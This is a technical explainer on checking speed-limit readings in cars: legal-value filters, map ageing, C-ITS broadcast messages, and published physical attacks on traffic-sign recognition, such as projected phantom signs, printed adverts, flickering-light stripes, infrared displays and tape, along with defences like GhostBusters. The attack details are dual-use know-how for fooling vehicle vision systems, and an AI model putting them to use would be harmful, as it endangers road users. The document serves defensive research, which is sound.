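Whether a list of legal speed limits rejects a reading of 85 mph depends on the area it covers. A list for the whole United States must include 85 because a toll road in Texas has that limit, while a list for California, where the highest limit is 70, can leave it out. With the national list, the driver would still see 85 on the display, but the cruise control would stay at 35 unless the driver confirmed the change.

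The filter cannot catch the second error, because 50 is a normal limit in European towns. Any rule that rejected this 50 would also reject genuine ones. The error matters because a car at 50 km/h has 2.8 times the kinetic energy it has at 30, and needs about 2.8 times the distance to brake. Detecting it requires a source that records the limit on that particular street, such as an accurate map.

### Borders and changes in the law

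A filter set to the wrong country rejects correct signs. Under EU rules, the car may detect the country automatically or let the driver choose it, and it must keep a manual choice after a restart. If the driver forgets to change that choice after crossing a border, the filter keeps using the previous country's list of possible speed limits.

The problem is worse when a car crosses into a country that uses different units. Northern Ireland uses miles per hour and the Republic of Ireland uses kilometres per hour. A car still set to mph would reject the Republic's 80, 100 and 120 signs as illegal values. But it would accept a 60 sign, because 60 is a legal limit in both places, and treat it as 97 km/h. The rule therefore misses the unit error on slower roads. ManualsLib's *Starting & Driving* says its system may not work properly outside the area where the manufacturer sells the car.

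Changes in the law cause the same problem within a single country. If a country raises its highest limit, every car with the old list will reject the new signs. A change to a default limit is harder to notice. When Wales lowered its default from 30 to 20 mph in 2023, an old filter would have accepted the 20 mph signs, since 20 was already a legal limit. But the car would still have assumed a limit of 30 on streets with street lights and no speed limit signs.

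Manufacturers therefore need to store each limit with its country, region, vehicle category and dates of validity. The EU catalogue already gives dates for some signs, such as two pairs of Czech road signs that were valid only until 31 December 2025. With these dates, a manufacturer can send out a change in advance and the car can apply it on the right day. If the list is out of date, the car should treat an unknown value as doubtful, as the pseudocode does, instead of discarding it.

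EU law requires manufacturers to include changes to the sign catalogue in their updates. But the approval tests leave out signs whose meaning changed in the previous 12 months, unless the manufacturer asks to include them. A new car can therefore pass with rules that are almost a year out of date.

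## Testing whether the sign is real

A filter that rejects impossible speed limits will accept a 50 km/h sign projected onto a tree, because 50 is an ordinary limit. Other checks test the object the number appears on instead of the number. A real sign has a standard size, shape and colour, stands beside or above the road, and reflects light in a particular way.

### Size and position

A camera can't measure size from a single image, because a small sign nearby looks the same as a large one far away. With a focal length of 1,500 pixels, a 60 cm sign 30 metres away is 30 pixels wide, and so is a 16 cm sign 8 metres away. The car's movement separates the two. If the sign grows from w₁ to w₂ pixels while the car drives d metres towards it, then

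remaining distance = d × w₁ / (w₂ − w₁)

true width = w₂ × remaining distance / focal length

Suppose the sign grows from 30 to 45 pixels. If the car drove 10 metres in that time, the sign is now 20 metres away and is 60 cm wide. If the car drove only 2.7 metres, the sign is about 16 cm wide, too small for an ordinary road sign. A sticker on a coach travelling at the car's speed does not grow, so it can't be standing at the roadside.

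The width estimate is poor at long range. As the car approaches from 30 to 27.3 metres, the 60 cm sign grows by only three pixels in the image, and a one-pixel error makes it seem anywhere from 45 to 90 cm wide, so the car has to come closer before it can use the estimate.

Once the software has the distance to a sign, it can also calculate the sign's height. A sign 30 metres away and 45 pixels above the horizon is 0.9 metres higher than the camera. But braking tilts the camera, and a tilt of one degree changes the result by half a metre.

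Position is a weaker test because genuine signs can hang from gantries, stand on low frames at roadworks or be mounted on maintenance trucks. A sign in the middle of the lane or among the leaves of a tree is suspicious, but a car that accepted only signs on permanent posts would miss many temporary limits.

### Phantom signs

Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues (2019), at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, showed in *MobilBye* that some products checked little of this. They tested the Mobileye 630 PRO, a camera and small display that drivers can add to an existing car, by projecting speed-limit signs onto a white screen and driving a Renault Captur towards it at about 25 km/h.

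The device accepted signs in the wrong colours, even in black and white. It rejected all seven wrong shapes the team tried, including a triangle and a star, and did not detect signs less than 16 cm across. It accepted a fake sign that appeared for only 100 milliseconds, so it can't have required frames to agree for a full second.

The team also projected 21 numbers, most of which are not real speed limits. The device ignored 15 of them, but it read 88 as 80 and 190 as 110. The order of the checks matters because a legal-value filter placed after the camera would have received an ordinary 80. In the final test, the team projected from a drone, and the device displayed 90 km/h on a city street with a limit of 30.

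*Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), from the same university, extended the attack to a car that acts on what it detects. The researchers defined a phantom as a projected or displayed object without depth. On a closed road, a Tesla Model X slowed from 18 to 14 mph for a phantom pedestrian. The team then put a 42-inch television on a campus road and played an advertisement in which a stop sign appeared for half a second, and Tesla's Autopilot stopped the car.

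According to WIRED's *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, a phantom image reliably fooled the Tesla if it lasted 0.42 seconds and the Mobileye device if it lasted 0.125 seconds. The Tesla results are for stop signs and a pedestrian, so they do not show that a phantom speed limit sign would have changed the car's cruising speed.

The Model X had radar and ultrasonic sensors as well as cameras, but still braked for an object that only the cameras had detected. Charlie Miller, who led vehicle security at the self-driving company Cruise, told WIRED that the trick would not have worked on lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Ben Nassi, one of the researchers, replied that a car that ignores everything its other sensors haven't confirmed will probably have some accidents. That objection is serious when the object might be a pedestrian, but less so when a sign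 shows a higher speed limit, because wrongly ignoring the sign would do little harm.

Lidar may not reliably show whether a sign is real either. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) combined a false camera detection with false lidar points at the same place, so that both sensors showed an object that did not exist. They emulated the attack in the sensor data, so it is unclear how hard it would be to carry out against a moving car.

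### GhostBusters

The Ben-Gurion team also designed GhostBusters, a phantom detector that needs only the camera. It uses four small neural networks, each limited to one kind of evidence.

| Network | What it receives | What can expose a phantom |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The surroundings, with the sign masked out | A place where no sign would stand |
| Surface | The sign in full colour | Bricks or leaves showing through |
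| Light | The brightness of each pixel | More light than a painted sign reflects |
| Depth | The movement of pixels between two frames | A sign that moves exactly like the wall behind it |

A fifth network combines the features that the other four compute. These features hold more information than four labels of "real" or "fake" would.

For training and testing, the team filmed real signs on city streets at night and phantoms on nine surfaces. GhostBusters detected 99.4% of the phantoms and rejected no real signs. One ordinary network trained for the same task detected 97.6%. The detector in the first version of *Phantom of the ADAS*, from January 2020, had no depth network and scored 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing.

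The finding of zero errors on real signs needs some caution, because the team set the threshold so that no real sign in the test would fail. The test also had only 5,108 images, including the phantoms. Even if every image had shown a real sign, zero errors would be compatible with a true error rate of about 1 in 1,700. At that rate, a car that passes 100 real signs a day could wrongly reject one about every 17 days.

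Separating the evidence makes the detector harder to fool. The team tried eight attacks with full knowledge of the networks, and the networks were far more accurate together than alone. An attacker with a projector controls the colours of the image but has little control over the wall it lands on. Choosing a smooth wall gets around the surface check, but a speed-limit sign would look out of place there.

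Depth is less useful for signs than for pedestrians because real signs are flat too. The light test could reject electronic speed-limit signs, which produce their own light, if the detector was trained on painted signs. The EU approval tests include an electronic sign.

### Attacks without a projector

Later attacks avoided some of these clues. *bAdvertisement* (2022) describes printed advertisements in which the Mobileye 630 PRO detected a road sign. The work was motivated by the fact that defenses against hacked digital billboards were already available. A printed advertisement reflects light normally, has a smooth surface and stays in view for the whole approach, so only the sign's size and surroundings are likely to reveal that it is fake.

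*Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) goes further by using a genuine sign. Many cameras record an image row by row, so a lamp that flickers too fast for the eye to see can leave coloured stripes across the sign in the image. The post, position and depth are real, so a phantom detector could use only the strange light or surface, and it would need training on such cases. In *Invisible Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign* (2025), Guo, Wu and colleagues extended that work to cover defenses.

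### Reasoning about shape, colour and text

Rules about what signs look like can correct a classifier even when the sign is real. *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021) describes KEMLP, a system that links a sign classifier to separate detectors for shape, colour and content. Each link is a logical rule whose weight the system learns from examples.

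KEMLP checks a classifier's answer against rules such as "a stop sign is an octagon". For each possible answer, it adds up the weights of everything consistent with that answer. In one example, the classifier has a weight of 2 and the rule a weight of 3. If the classifier reports a stop sign but the shape detector finds no octagon, "stop sign" scores 2 and "not a stop sign" scores 3, so KEMLP rejects the classifier's answer.

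| Possible answer | Classifier agrees (2) | Rule holds (3) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | Yes | No | 2 |
| Another sign | No | Yes | 3 |

Leaving aside how common stop signs are, the probability of a stop sign is

e² / (e² + e³) = 27%

Without the rule, the probability of a stop sign would be e² / (e² + 1) = 88%. If the detector finds an octagon, the rule holds for both answers and the probability stays at 88%. The rule can therefore only lower the probability of a stop sign.

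The system needs a rule in the other direction, such as "a sign with the word STOP is a stop sign", to recover a stop sign that the classifier missed. With the same weights, a text detector that finds the word would raise the probability of a stop sign from 12% to 73%.

Gürel and colleagues tested KEMLP on 12 types of sign. Stickers on stop signs cut the accuracy of the classifier alone to 5%, and KEMLP raised it to 87.5% while still getting every unaltered sign right. All the percentages in this test are multiples of 2.5, which suggests that the test used only about 40 images. The gains were smaller against small changes to every pixel, with accuracy rising from 43% to 72% at medium strength and from 4% to 26% at the highest strength.

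These attacks targeted the classifier, not the shape and text detectors. The theory behind KEMLP also assumes that, for a given type of sign, the classifier and the detectors make mistakes independently, but fog or a large sticker could easily affect several of them at once.

For speed limits, these rules have the same weakness as PercepGuard's motion check, because European 30 and 80 signs differ only in their digits. Colour rules also need exceptions, since electronic signs often show light digits on a black background.

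### Voting among different classifiers

A car can also run several classifiers on the same image and combine their outputs. Engineers call this an N-version system, after an older practice of having separate teams write the same program. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* tests it with AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, three neural networks of different designs.

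Each network's weight depends on how dangerous its mistakes are. The designers gave every possible confusion between two signs a score of 0, 1 or 10. For example, reading a 30 sign as 80 scores 10, while mistaking a pedestrian crossing for a school crossing scores 0. A network's risk is its average score over a set of test images, and its weight is inversely proportional to that risk. This gave AlexNet a weight of 0.126, VGG16 0.301 and EfficientNetB0 0.573.

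The system multiplies each network's probabilities by its weight and adds them up. Suppose the networks see a 20 sign and consider only 20 and 70. AlexNet gives 20 a probability of 10%, VGG16 gives it 40% and EfficientNetB0 gives it 80%. The total for 20 is

0.126 × 0.10 + 0.301 × 0.40 + 0.573 × 0.80 = 0.59

The system outputs 20, although two of the three networks rated 70 as more likely. To work well, it has to use the networks' probabilities. If it used only a weighted vote of each network's top choice, the output would always match EfficientNetB0's choice, because that network has more than half of the total weight.

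The networks learned from a German collection of sign photographs. The table shows results for half of the collection's 12,630 test images, before and after a digital attack that repeatedly makes small changes to the pixels. Severe errors are those with a score of 10.

| System | Correct, normal images | Severe errors | Correct, attacked images | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.28% | 33 | 46.90% | 539 |
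| VGG16 | 97.34% | 20 | 56.77% | 195 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 98.16% | 16 | 55.47% | 118 |
| Majority vote | 97.89% | 16 | 61.74% | 338 |
| Weighted probabilities | 98.35% | 14 | 62.20% | 48 |

The study compares the voting systems mainly with AlexNet, the weakest of the three networks, which makes the improvement look larger than it is. Under attack, weighted voting was only about five percentage points more accurate than the best single network and still got 38% of the images wrong. It did much better on severe errors, making 48 compared with EfficientNetB0's 118. Simple majority voting made 338, partly because it was designed to use AlexNet's answer whenever all three networks disagreed.

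On a second collection, of Arabic signs, weighted voting was right on 93% of the attacked images and EfficientNetB0 on 92%.

None of these attacks involved a physical sign. Faint changes in the pixels may affect each network differently, but tape on a digit changes the image for all of them. The networks also learned from the same photographs, so they can make the same mistakes.

### A defense against one kind of light

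Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026), in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, show the risk of relying on a single physical clue to defend against attacks. They put a small spinning display in front of a sign. The display emitted near-infrared light, which people can't see but a camera without an infrared filter records as a bright magenta patch. The method works only in dim light, because the camera's exposure has to last for a full turn of the display.

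The team drove towards a 30 km/h sign five times in an indoor car park, at up to 10 km/h, and ran seven classifiers on the video. The classifiers misread between 23% and 98% of the frames, depending on the run and the classifier. In the stationary tests, they most often misread the sign as "no vehicles", so the usual effect was to miss the speed limit rather than read a higher one.

Two classifiers misread every image of the attacked sign when the camera lens had no infrared filter, and read every image correctly when it had one. However, a filter can weaken the camera's view at night, and manufacturers can't easily add one to cars already on the road.

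The team therefore also wrote a software detector. It looks for overexposed areas where strong red and blue pixels outnumber strong green ones, the pattern that the magenta light produces on this camera sensor.

| Test | Attacked images detected |
|---|---|
| Stop sign | 79.25% |
| Stop sign at night | 98.89% |
| 30 km/h sign | 78.39% |
| 30 km/h sign at night | 89.08% |
| 30 km/h sign, 10 cm display | 66.26% |
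| 30 km/h sign, 20 cm display | 55.45% |
| Portable display | 98.30% |

It raised two false alarms in about 27,000 images without an attack, but at 15 frames per second those images amount to only half an hour of video. They also came from the team's own test scenes, which contain far fewer coloured lights than a city street at night.

Kühr and colleagues then built a version with visible light. Blue, cyan and magenta discs caused a stop sign to be misread in every frame, at all four distances from 5 to 20 metres. An infrared filter doesn't block visible light, and a blue or cyan disc lacks the strong red that the software looks for. They report no detection rates for this version, but a detector designed around the magenta tint would probably miss many of these attacks. The attack is no longer hidden, because people can see the discs, but a driver noticing one doesn't correct the camera's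 reading.

### The counterfeit sign

A fake sign passes every test described here if it is metal, has the right size and reflective coating, and stands on a proper post beside the road. It has depth, a realistic surface and the right shape and colours, and three different classifiers will all read the number on it. When Nassi and colleagues suggested lidar as a defence against projections, they acknowledged that an attacker could make a solid sign and put it anywhere.

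A genuine sign can also mislead a car. A road crew may leave a 50 sign behind after finishing work, or the wind may turn a sign towards the wrong street. Testing whether these signs are real can't reveal that they don't apply.

These tests would also miss McAfee's tape, because black tape next to a black digit doesn't change the sign's size or shape and barely changes its surface. GhostBusters learned to recognize a projected image by the bricks or leaves behind it, and that training doesn't prepare it to detect two inches of tape.

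Physical checks still make an attack more difficult. An attacker with a drone or a hacked billboard can act from a distance and leave no object behind, but one who puts up a metal sign has to go to the site, risks being seen and leaves evidence. Human drivers will also see the sign and may report it.

Nassi and colleagues proposed verifying who issued a sign by adding a QR code that contains the sign's type, its coordinates and a digital signature. A forger couldn't produce a valid signature, and a code copied from another street would contain the wrong coordinates, although false satellite signals could make the car's position appear to match them. Tape on the digits of a 35 sign would not change the code, so the car would still read 35 from it.

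Until every sign has a code, cars must also accept signs without one, so a forger can leave the code off.

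## Signs broadcast by radio from the roadside

A road authority can also send the speed limit to cars by radio, with a digital signature that, unlike a metal sign, a forger can't copy. Tape, dirt and projectors can't change the broadcast limit. European engineers call such services cooperative intelligent transport systems (C-ITS). Transmitters already stand along thousands of kilometres of European main roads, but carmakers seem to use them for hazard warnings rather than for the speed limit shown on the dashboard.

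### What the message contains

In Europe, roadside transmitters broadcast road signs in the in-vehicle information message. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Cooperative ITS — Dictionary of in-vehicle information (IVI) data structures* (2024) defines its format. One part of the message identifies the issuer and gives the times when the information is valid, another describes stretches of road, and a third gives the sign, its value, and the lanes and vehicles it applies to. An optional part describes the lane layout.

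Each limit has two zones. The relevance zone is the road where the limit applies, and the detection zone is the approach, where the car should tell the driver about the limit ahead. In its *Automotive Requirements for the Infrastructure to Vehicle Information (IVI) Service* (2024), the CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium, an association of carmakers, suppliers and research organisations, wants detection zones on motorways to be 800 to 2,000 metres long. At 100 km/h, that gives the driver 29 to 72 seconds' notice.

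Mobilidata's *IVIM*, the documentation of a Flemish traffic-data programme, includes a complete message for a 30 km/h limit. The message defines the zone as a chain of 14 points covering about 40 metres of road, and gives a compass heading of 207.5 degrees, the lane number and a validity of ten minutes. The position accuracy fields contain only the code for "unavailable", so the car can't determine how accurate the coordinates are.

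The closest US equivalent is the Traveler Information Message. It contains a start time, a duration in minutes, a region with a direction of travel, and codes for the sign's content. The newer Road Safety Message describes work zones in more detail.

### One 60 km/h limit, from the control room to the dashboard

Suppose a crew closes one lane of a motorway from 20:00 to 05:00 and lowers the limit from 100 to 60 km/h over 3 km. The message could contain:

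| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Issuer and message number | Motorway operator, 412 |
| Status | New |
| Valid | 20:00 to 05:00 |
| Sign | Speed limit, 60 km/h |
| Detection zone | The 1,500 m before the first sign |
| Relevance zone | The 3 km of roadworks |
| Direction | Northbound |
| Lanes and vehicles | All |

It reaches the driver in these steps:

1. An operator enters the roadworks in the traffic centre's system, or a sign trailer reports its position and what its panel shows.
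2. Software turns this into a message and draws the zones along the centre of the carriageway.
3. The sending station signs the message.
4. A roadside unit repeats it every half second. The operator can also send it over the mobile network.
5. The car checks the signature and the time, then compares its own position and direction with the zones.
6. In the detection zone, the car can announce the 60 ahead. In the relevance zone, 60 becomes a candidate limit beside those from the camera and the map.
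7. Arbitration picks one, and the dashboard shows it.

The standards let carmakers decide how a vehicle handles the messages it receives. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Cooperative systems — Contextual speeds* (2016), for example, covers speed-limit messages but not their handling in the vehicle.

The roadside unit repeats its message, which makes reception reliable. With a range of 800 metres, a car at 100 km/h has 29 seconds to receive the message before it passes the unit, enough for 57 copies. Even if interference destroyed nine out of ten copies at random, the car would miss all of them only 0.25% of the time.

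The relevance zone also marks where a limit ends, which is hard to determine with a camera. The consortium therefore recommends not sending end-of-limit signs. A car that misses the last sign of the roadworks would still return to 100 at the right place.

Ending a limit early is harder. If the crew finishes at 03:00, the roadside unit broadcasts a cancellation for five minutes. A car that is out of radio range but still inside the zone doesn't receive it, and keeps the 60 limit until the zone ends. This delays the driver by two minutes at most.

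The opposite error, letting a message expire too early, is more dangerous. An operator could make each message valid for only a few minutes and keep renewing it. A car stuck in a queue beyond the unit's range would then miss the renewal and drop the 60 limit while workers were still beside it. The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium's 2023 edition of the same requirements therefore forbids an expiry time earlier than the real end of the limit. Mobilidata's ten minutes are less of a problem, because its messages travel over the mobile network and the car can receive a renewal wherever it has a signal.

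### Short-range radio and the mobile network

Most European roadside units use a variant of Wi-Fi. It needs no subscription and delivers a message within milliseconds, but only near the unit. The mobile network reaches much further and needs no new equipment on the road, but the message has to pass through one or more servers. C-Roads, the platform through which European countries coordinate these services, treats the two as complementary, according to slides by Boehm.

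The mobile-network option is less mature. A 2025 Finnish study for the transport agency Traficom found shortcomings in the C-Roads specifications for long-range communication and could not recommend one technical solution over the others. It suggested starting with infrastructure-to-vehicle messages that contain no personal data, which would include speed limits.

Traffic-information services can also carry limits in a dedicated format. ISO (2023) describes one such format, which distinguishes lanes and vehicle types and is meant partly for temporary and changed limits that map databases don't yet contain.

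### What a signature proves

A chain of certificates secures these messages. A root authority that every car trusts certifies an issuing authority, which gives each station a certificate containing a public key and a list of permissions. The station computes a signature from the message and a matching private key, which it keeps secret. The car uses the public key to check the signature, then follows the certificates back to the root. If anyone changes a speed limit from 60 to 80 on the way, the signature check fails.

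A certificate's permissions limit what a thief can do with a stolen key. A certificate that covers only hazard warnings can't authorize a speed limit. According to the consortium, a station that sends messages on behalf of another provider needs a separate certificate for that provider.

An attacker could instead record a genuine message and replay it. The signature covers the time of sending, so the car can reject an old recording. It also covers the zones, so a recording from one motorway has no effect on another unless the attacker also falsifies the car's satellite position.

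A signature proves only that someone with the right key sent the message, not that the limit is correct. If an operator types 80 instead of 60, or picks the southbound carriageway instead of the northbound one, the station signs the wrong message and every car accepts the signature. The ISO standard on contextual speeds explicitly excludes how authorities produce and check the information.

Sign trailers stand unattended beside the road, and a thief who takes one may get a working transmitter with valid certificates. Secure hardware can stop the thief from copying the private key, but the transmitter may keep signing messages as long as it has power.

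The authorities then have to make the certificates useless. The US design sends cars a list of revoked certificates. The European design relies mainly on giving each station certificates that expire soon and refusing to issue new ones. If the stolen trailer holds certificates for the next six days, cars will accept its messages for that long. A revocation list can work faster, but only in cars that have received the latest version.

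Misbehaviour detection, which has to happen before a certificate can be revoked, means comparing messages with other evidence and reporting conflicts to the authority that manages the certificates. If a unit broadcasts a limit of 30 on a motorway while cameras in 200 passing cars read 100, the unit is probably wrong. A single report could come from a camera error, or from an attacker trying to get an honest unit shut down, so the authority needs reports from many different vehicles. This method can't detect an operator's mistake that also appears on the electronic sign, because the camera and the message agree.

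### Position errors, faulty zones and jamming

The consortium allows the points of a zone to lie up to 3 metres to the side of the true centre of the carriageway, or 1 metre if the message is meant to support automated driving. A motorway lane is about 3.5 metres wide, so a 3-metre error could apply a correct limit for one lane to the lane beside it.

The car's own position adds a second error. Bauder, Festag and colleagues (2024), in *Data accuracy in Vehicle-to-X cooperative awareness messages*, measured it on a test track with three production Volkswagens. They compared the positions the cars broadcast with those from a reference system accurate to a centimetre. At constant speed, the median error was 2.03 metres along the road and 0.29 metres across it. The error along the road hardly matters for a speed limit, since a car at 100 km/h covers 2 metres in 0.07 seconds. The error across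 the road was small enough to identify the lane in most cases.

These were ideal conditions, with clear weather and no tall buildings nearby. The errors would be larger in a city or a mountain valley. The cars did not report how accurate their positions were. The newest of the three models did best, which suggests that the technology was still improving.

Exit ramps are difficult even when the car's position is accurate to within a few metres. A ramp at first runs beside the motorway in the same direction, so neither the car's position nor its heading reliably shows which road it is on. The 2023 requirements therefore list the use of the heading field as an open question. Bargeton and colleagues tracked lane changes with the camera because of the same problem.

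An attacker can jam the channel without knowing any keys or message formats. A transmitter that fills the channel with noise keeps cars from receiving anything, and the 57 copies don't help because the noise affects all of them. Jamming can't create a false limit, but it leaves the car to rely on its camera and map, as most cars do today.

A car should treat a broadcast as evidence for a speed limit, but it should not reject a sign just because no broadcast matches it. Under the consortium's requirements, a roadside unit sends nothing if it has a fault or if its gantry has been dark for more than five minutes. A missing message can therefore mean that no limit is on display, that the unit is broken or that someone is jamming it. If a car rejected every sign that had no matching broadcast, a jammer could make it ignore a genuine 60 limit at roadworks.

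### Deployment in Europe

Roadside equipment is spreading quickly. In January 2026, C-Roads counted about 5,900 roadside units, according to the European Commission's *Analysis of the Member States’ 2025 ITS reports* (2026). About 3,900 of them stand on the trans-European network of main roads. The services cover 32,700 km of those roads, but on 12,000 km of that, cars can receive them only over the mobile network.

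The other 20,700 km have one unit for every 5.3 km on average. If each unit reaches 800 metres in each direction, a car is within range for about 30% of the distance, so it has to store messages and apply them later.

Flanders has complete coverage, but only through mobile networks, while Slovenia covers 40% of its road network with roadside units and the rest through mobile networks. Germany had about 1,500 roadworks trailers with transmitters by June 2025, according to *Improving safety and efficiency of European roads with C-ITS*, a summary by the EU's infrastructure agency, CINEA. Those trailers warn of roadworks but don't necessarily send the speed limit. The C-Roads services include in-vehicle speed limits, but the coverage figures don't show on how many kilometres of road drivers could receive them.

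Some of these messages lack the protection described above. Some countries told the Commission that their services did not use secured and trusted messages, and so no longer counted as C-ITS under the amended EU directive.

The EU also has no binding technical rules. The Commission adopted a regulation in 2019, but Parliament and the Council objected and it never took effect. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) describes a new attempt, which had got as far as a workshop in 2025 and plans for a study in 2026. C-Roads and the carmakers' consortium published their first joint profile for short-range radio in September 2025.

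### Cars that receive the messages

Volkswagen's fleet is by far the best documented. The group had built 2.3 million cars with its Car2X radio by late 2025, according to *45.000 fewer crashes. It starts with a signal* (2025) by CARIAD, the group's software company. The function is an optional extra on most models, including the Golf and the ID.3, and drivers have to switch it on.

When Bauder and colleagues tested their three Volkswagens in 2022, no other make on the EU market had the technology. The cars supported messages about a vehicle's own position and movement and messages about hazards, but not the type that carries road signs. A later generation added functions that use roadside infrastructure, according to *C-ITS Deployment on Austrian Motorways* (2023), a presentation by the Austrian motorway operator ASFINAG.

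Volkswagen's *A milestone for greater road safety* describes warnings about queues, accidents and roadworks, and adaptive cruise control that can slow the car for a queue the driver can't yet see. Neither Volkswagen nor CARIAD mentions using a broadcast to set the displayed speed limit. The European Commission's ISA rules would allow this, since they permit the use of infrastructure signals and, for temporary signs, data shared by other vehicles.

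Euro NCAP's new criteria award points for local hazard warnings if the manufacturer shares its own hazard data, according to the European Road Safety Charter's *DFRS and Euro NCAP join forces for safer roads in Europe* (2025). That will put more receivers and data connections into cars, but the criteria give carmakers little reason to use broadcast speed limits, because they can earn the points without them.

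### The United States and work-zone data feeds

A dispute over radio spectrum delayed US deployment by years. In 2020 the Federal Communications Commission gave 45 of the 75 MHz reserved for vehicle radio to Wi-Fi and other unlicensed uses. Its final rules, set in 2024, reserve the remaining 30 MHz for C-V2X, a technology derived from mobile phones, and phase out the older Wi-Fi-based radios. European short-range units mostly use Wi-Fi-based radios, and a car built for one system can't receive the other.

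The US Department of Transportation awarded about $60 million in 2024 for projects in Arizona, Texas and Utah. In *C-V2X Technology Reaches U.S. Milestone* (2025), the industry group 5GAA announced the first US "Day One Deployment District". The group also introduced a common certificate policy for North America that year. These are still regional projects rather than a national service.

For roadworks, many US agencies use a cheaper method. They publish files on the internet in a shared format called the Work Zone Data Exchange. Each entry can list a work zone's position, direction, closed lanes, times and reduced speed limit. It can also show whether the times and positions have been verified or only estimated, which matters because crews start late and finish early. Navigation companies download the files and pass the information on, so the car doesn't need a special radio. But the car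 has to rely on the navigation company, because it doesn't receive a message signed by the agency that it can check.

*Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* argues for cameras instead, because infrastructure needs coordination, maintenance and investment that are hard to provide everywhere. That is true for a small crew with a few cones on a country road. But the paper's system often missed temporary signs, so a broadcast would be useful where an agency can afford one.

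### When a broadcast is a second source

A roadside broadcast is a good check on the camera's reading. It may also be a check on the map, depending on where the authority gets the number it broadcasts.

| Origin of the broadcast limit | Independent of the map? | Error it can share |
|---|---|---|
| Settings of an electronic sign or trailer | Yes | Wrong value on the sign |
| Roadworks plan in the traffic centre | Mostly | Works that start late or move |
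| Authority's database of permanent signs | No, if the map maker uses it too | Wrong or outdated entry |
| Work-zone feed sent through the map supplier | Only partly | Supplier's processing or matching error |

Suppose the map and the broadcast each give the wrong limit on 5% of roads. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.25% of roads. If half of each source's errors come from a shared database, both are wrong on about 2.6%, ten times as many, and they give the same wrong limit on nearly all of those roads. A car that treats their agreement as strong evidence will then overrule a camera that has read a new sign correctly. To avoid this, carmakers would need to know where each limit came from, but the broadcast's signature identifies only the sender.

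The consortium requires the broadcast message to match the legal meaning of the physical sign, and its requirements cover only signs that physically exist. The message is in effect a second copy of the sign, so a car can use it to detect that its camera misread the sign, but not that the authority put up the wrong one.

A broadcast could have exposed the misreading caused by McAfee's tape. However, the consortium wrote its requirements for motorways, and ordinary streets with a 35 mph limit will probably be among the last places to get transmitters.

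## When the map is old, incomplete or wrong

If the camera finds no sign and no roadside transmitter is in range, the car has only the speed limit stored in its map, which may be months or years old. About 10% of speed limits in the European Union change each year, according to HERE Technologies' *ISA data capture, accuracy, and processing* (2022). The company sells map data and doesn't explain how it counts a change, so the figure is a rough guide.

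### From the council's order to the map

In Britain, a speed limit that differs from the national default starts as a traffic regulation order, a legal document usually on paper. A crew then puts up the signs, and the map maker has to find out about the change. HERE gets limits from governments, commercial datasets, its own survey cars and the sensors of connected cars. It also supports volunteers who edit the map and monitors the media for announced changes. Google Maps uses AI to combine Street View imagery with the phone's position, according to *How Does Google Maps Know The Speed Limit* (Frank, 2026).

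A survey car records the signs that are actually there, but only on the day it drives past. If it visits a street every two years, it will record a change one year late on average. An official document can give the new limit before the signs change, so a map based on it may be early. In July 2022, Wileman (2022) complained in *Incorrect speed limits showing (Witney, OXON)* that his new Volkswagen showed 20 mph on two roads in the English town of Witney where the signs still showed 30. A public consultation on lowering the limit had just closed, and the council told him it had not changed anything yet. This is one driver's account, but it is consistent with a map maker entering a proposed limit as if it were already law.

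HERE's software compares incoming speed limits with stored ones and processes most of the differences automatically. The company also screens its database for abnormal values, such as a limit of 279 km/h. Like the legal-value filter in a car, this check misses plausible errors, such as a limit of 50 km/h that should be 30.

A map can also assign the correct limit to the wrong stretch of road. Maps often divide roads at junctions, but the sign may stand 200 metres further on. If the map starts the new limit at the junction, a car travelling at 80 km/h switches to it nine seconds too early. Some roads have different limits in each direction and need two entries. A part-time limit outside a school also needs its hours recorded, but official data don't always include them. The Welsh government's map on DataMapWales, *Exceptions to 20mph default speed limits*, leaves out all part-time 20 mph limits.

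### How old the map is in a new car

According to Audi's *91 MMI navigation database concerns* (2020), a bulletin for US dealers, navigation data could be almost a year old when an update reached dealers. HERE compiled the data and sent Audi a new version every quarter. Audi often tested it for several months, HERE corrected the faults, and Audi's regional markets then tested the result again.

The bulletin lists when HERE compiled each version and when Audi began installing it. Cars built from late May 2020 had map data from the third quarter of 2019, which was 8 to 11 months old when they left the factory. Cars built just before then had data from the first quarter of 2019, which was 14 to 17 months old. For one older system, the bulletin gives the same compilation date for the 2016/2017 and 2017/2018 discs, so an owner who bought the newer disc may not have received newer speed limits.

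Some updates never reach the car. Owners of another older system had to download the map from Audi's website and carry it to the car on an SD card. Audi switched off the download while it rebuilt the site and told dealers it had no date for restoring it. In the meantime, owners had to go to a service department.

### A simple ageing model

Suppose a share r of all limits changes each year, the car gets an update every T years, and producing an update takes L years. The data are L years old just after an update and L + T years old just before the next one, so their average age is L + T/2. The average share of outdated limits is therefore about

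outdated share = r × (L + T/2)

With illustrative values of r = 3%, T = 1 and L = 0.25, this gives 2.3%. The table compares that rate of change with HERE's 10%. A production time of nine months is close to what Audi's dates imply.

| Updates | Production time | Outdated if 3% change a year | Outdated if 10% change a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 3 months | 2.3% | 7.5% |
| Yearly | 9 months | 3.8% | 12.5% |
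| Monthly | 9 months | 2.4% | 7.9% |
| Monthly | 1 month | 0.4% | 1.3% |

A map that is updated monthly but takes nine months to produce has slightly more outdated speed limits than one that is updated yearly and takes three months to produce. A carmaker that advertises frequent updates may therefore still deliver old data.

For a car that never gets an update, r × age overestimates the share of outdated limits, because some roads change more than once. A better estimate is 1 − e^(−r × age). If the data were already nine months old at the start, 21% of the limits would be outdated after seven years at the lower rate and 54% at the higher one. The true share is probably smaller, because authorities tend to change some roads repeatedly and leave others alone.

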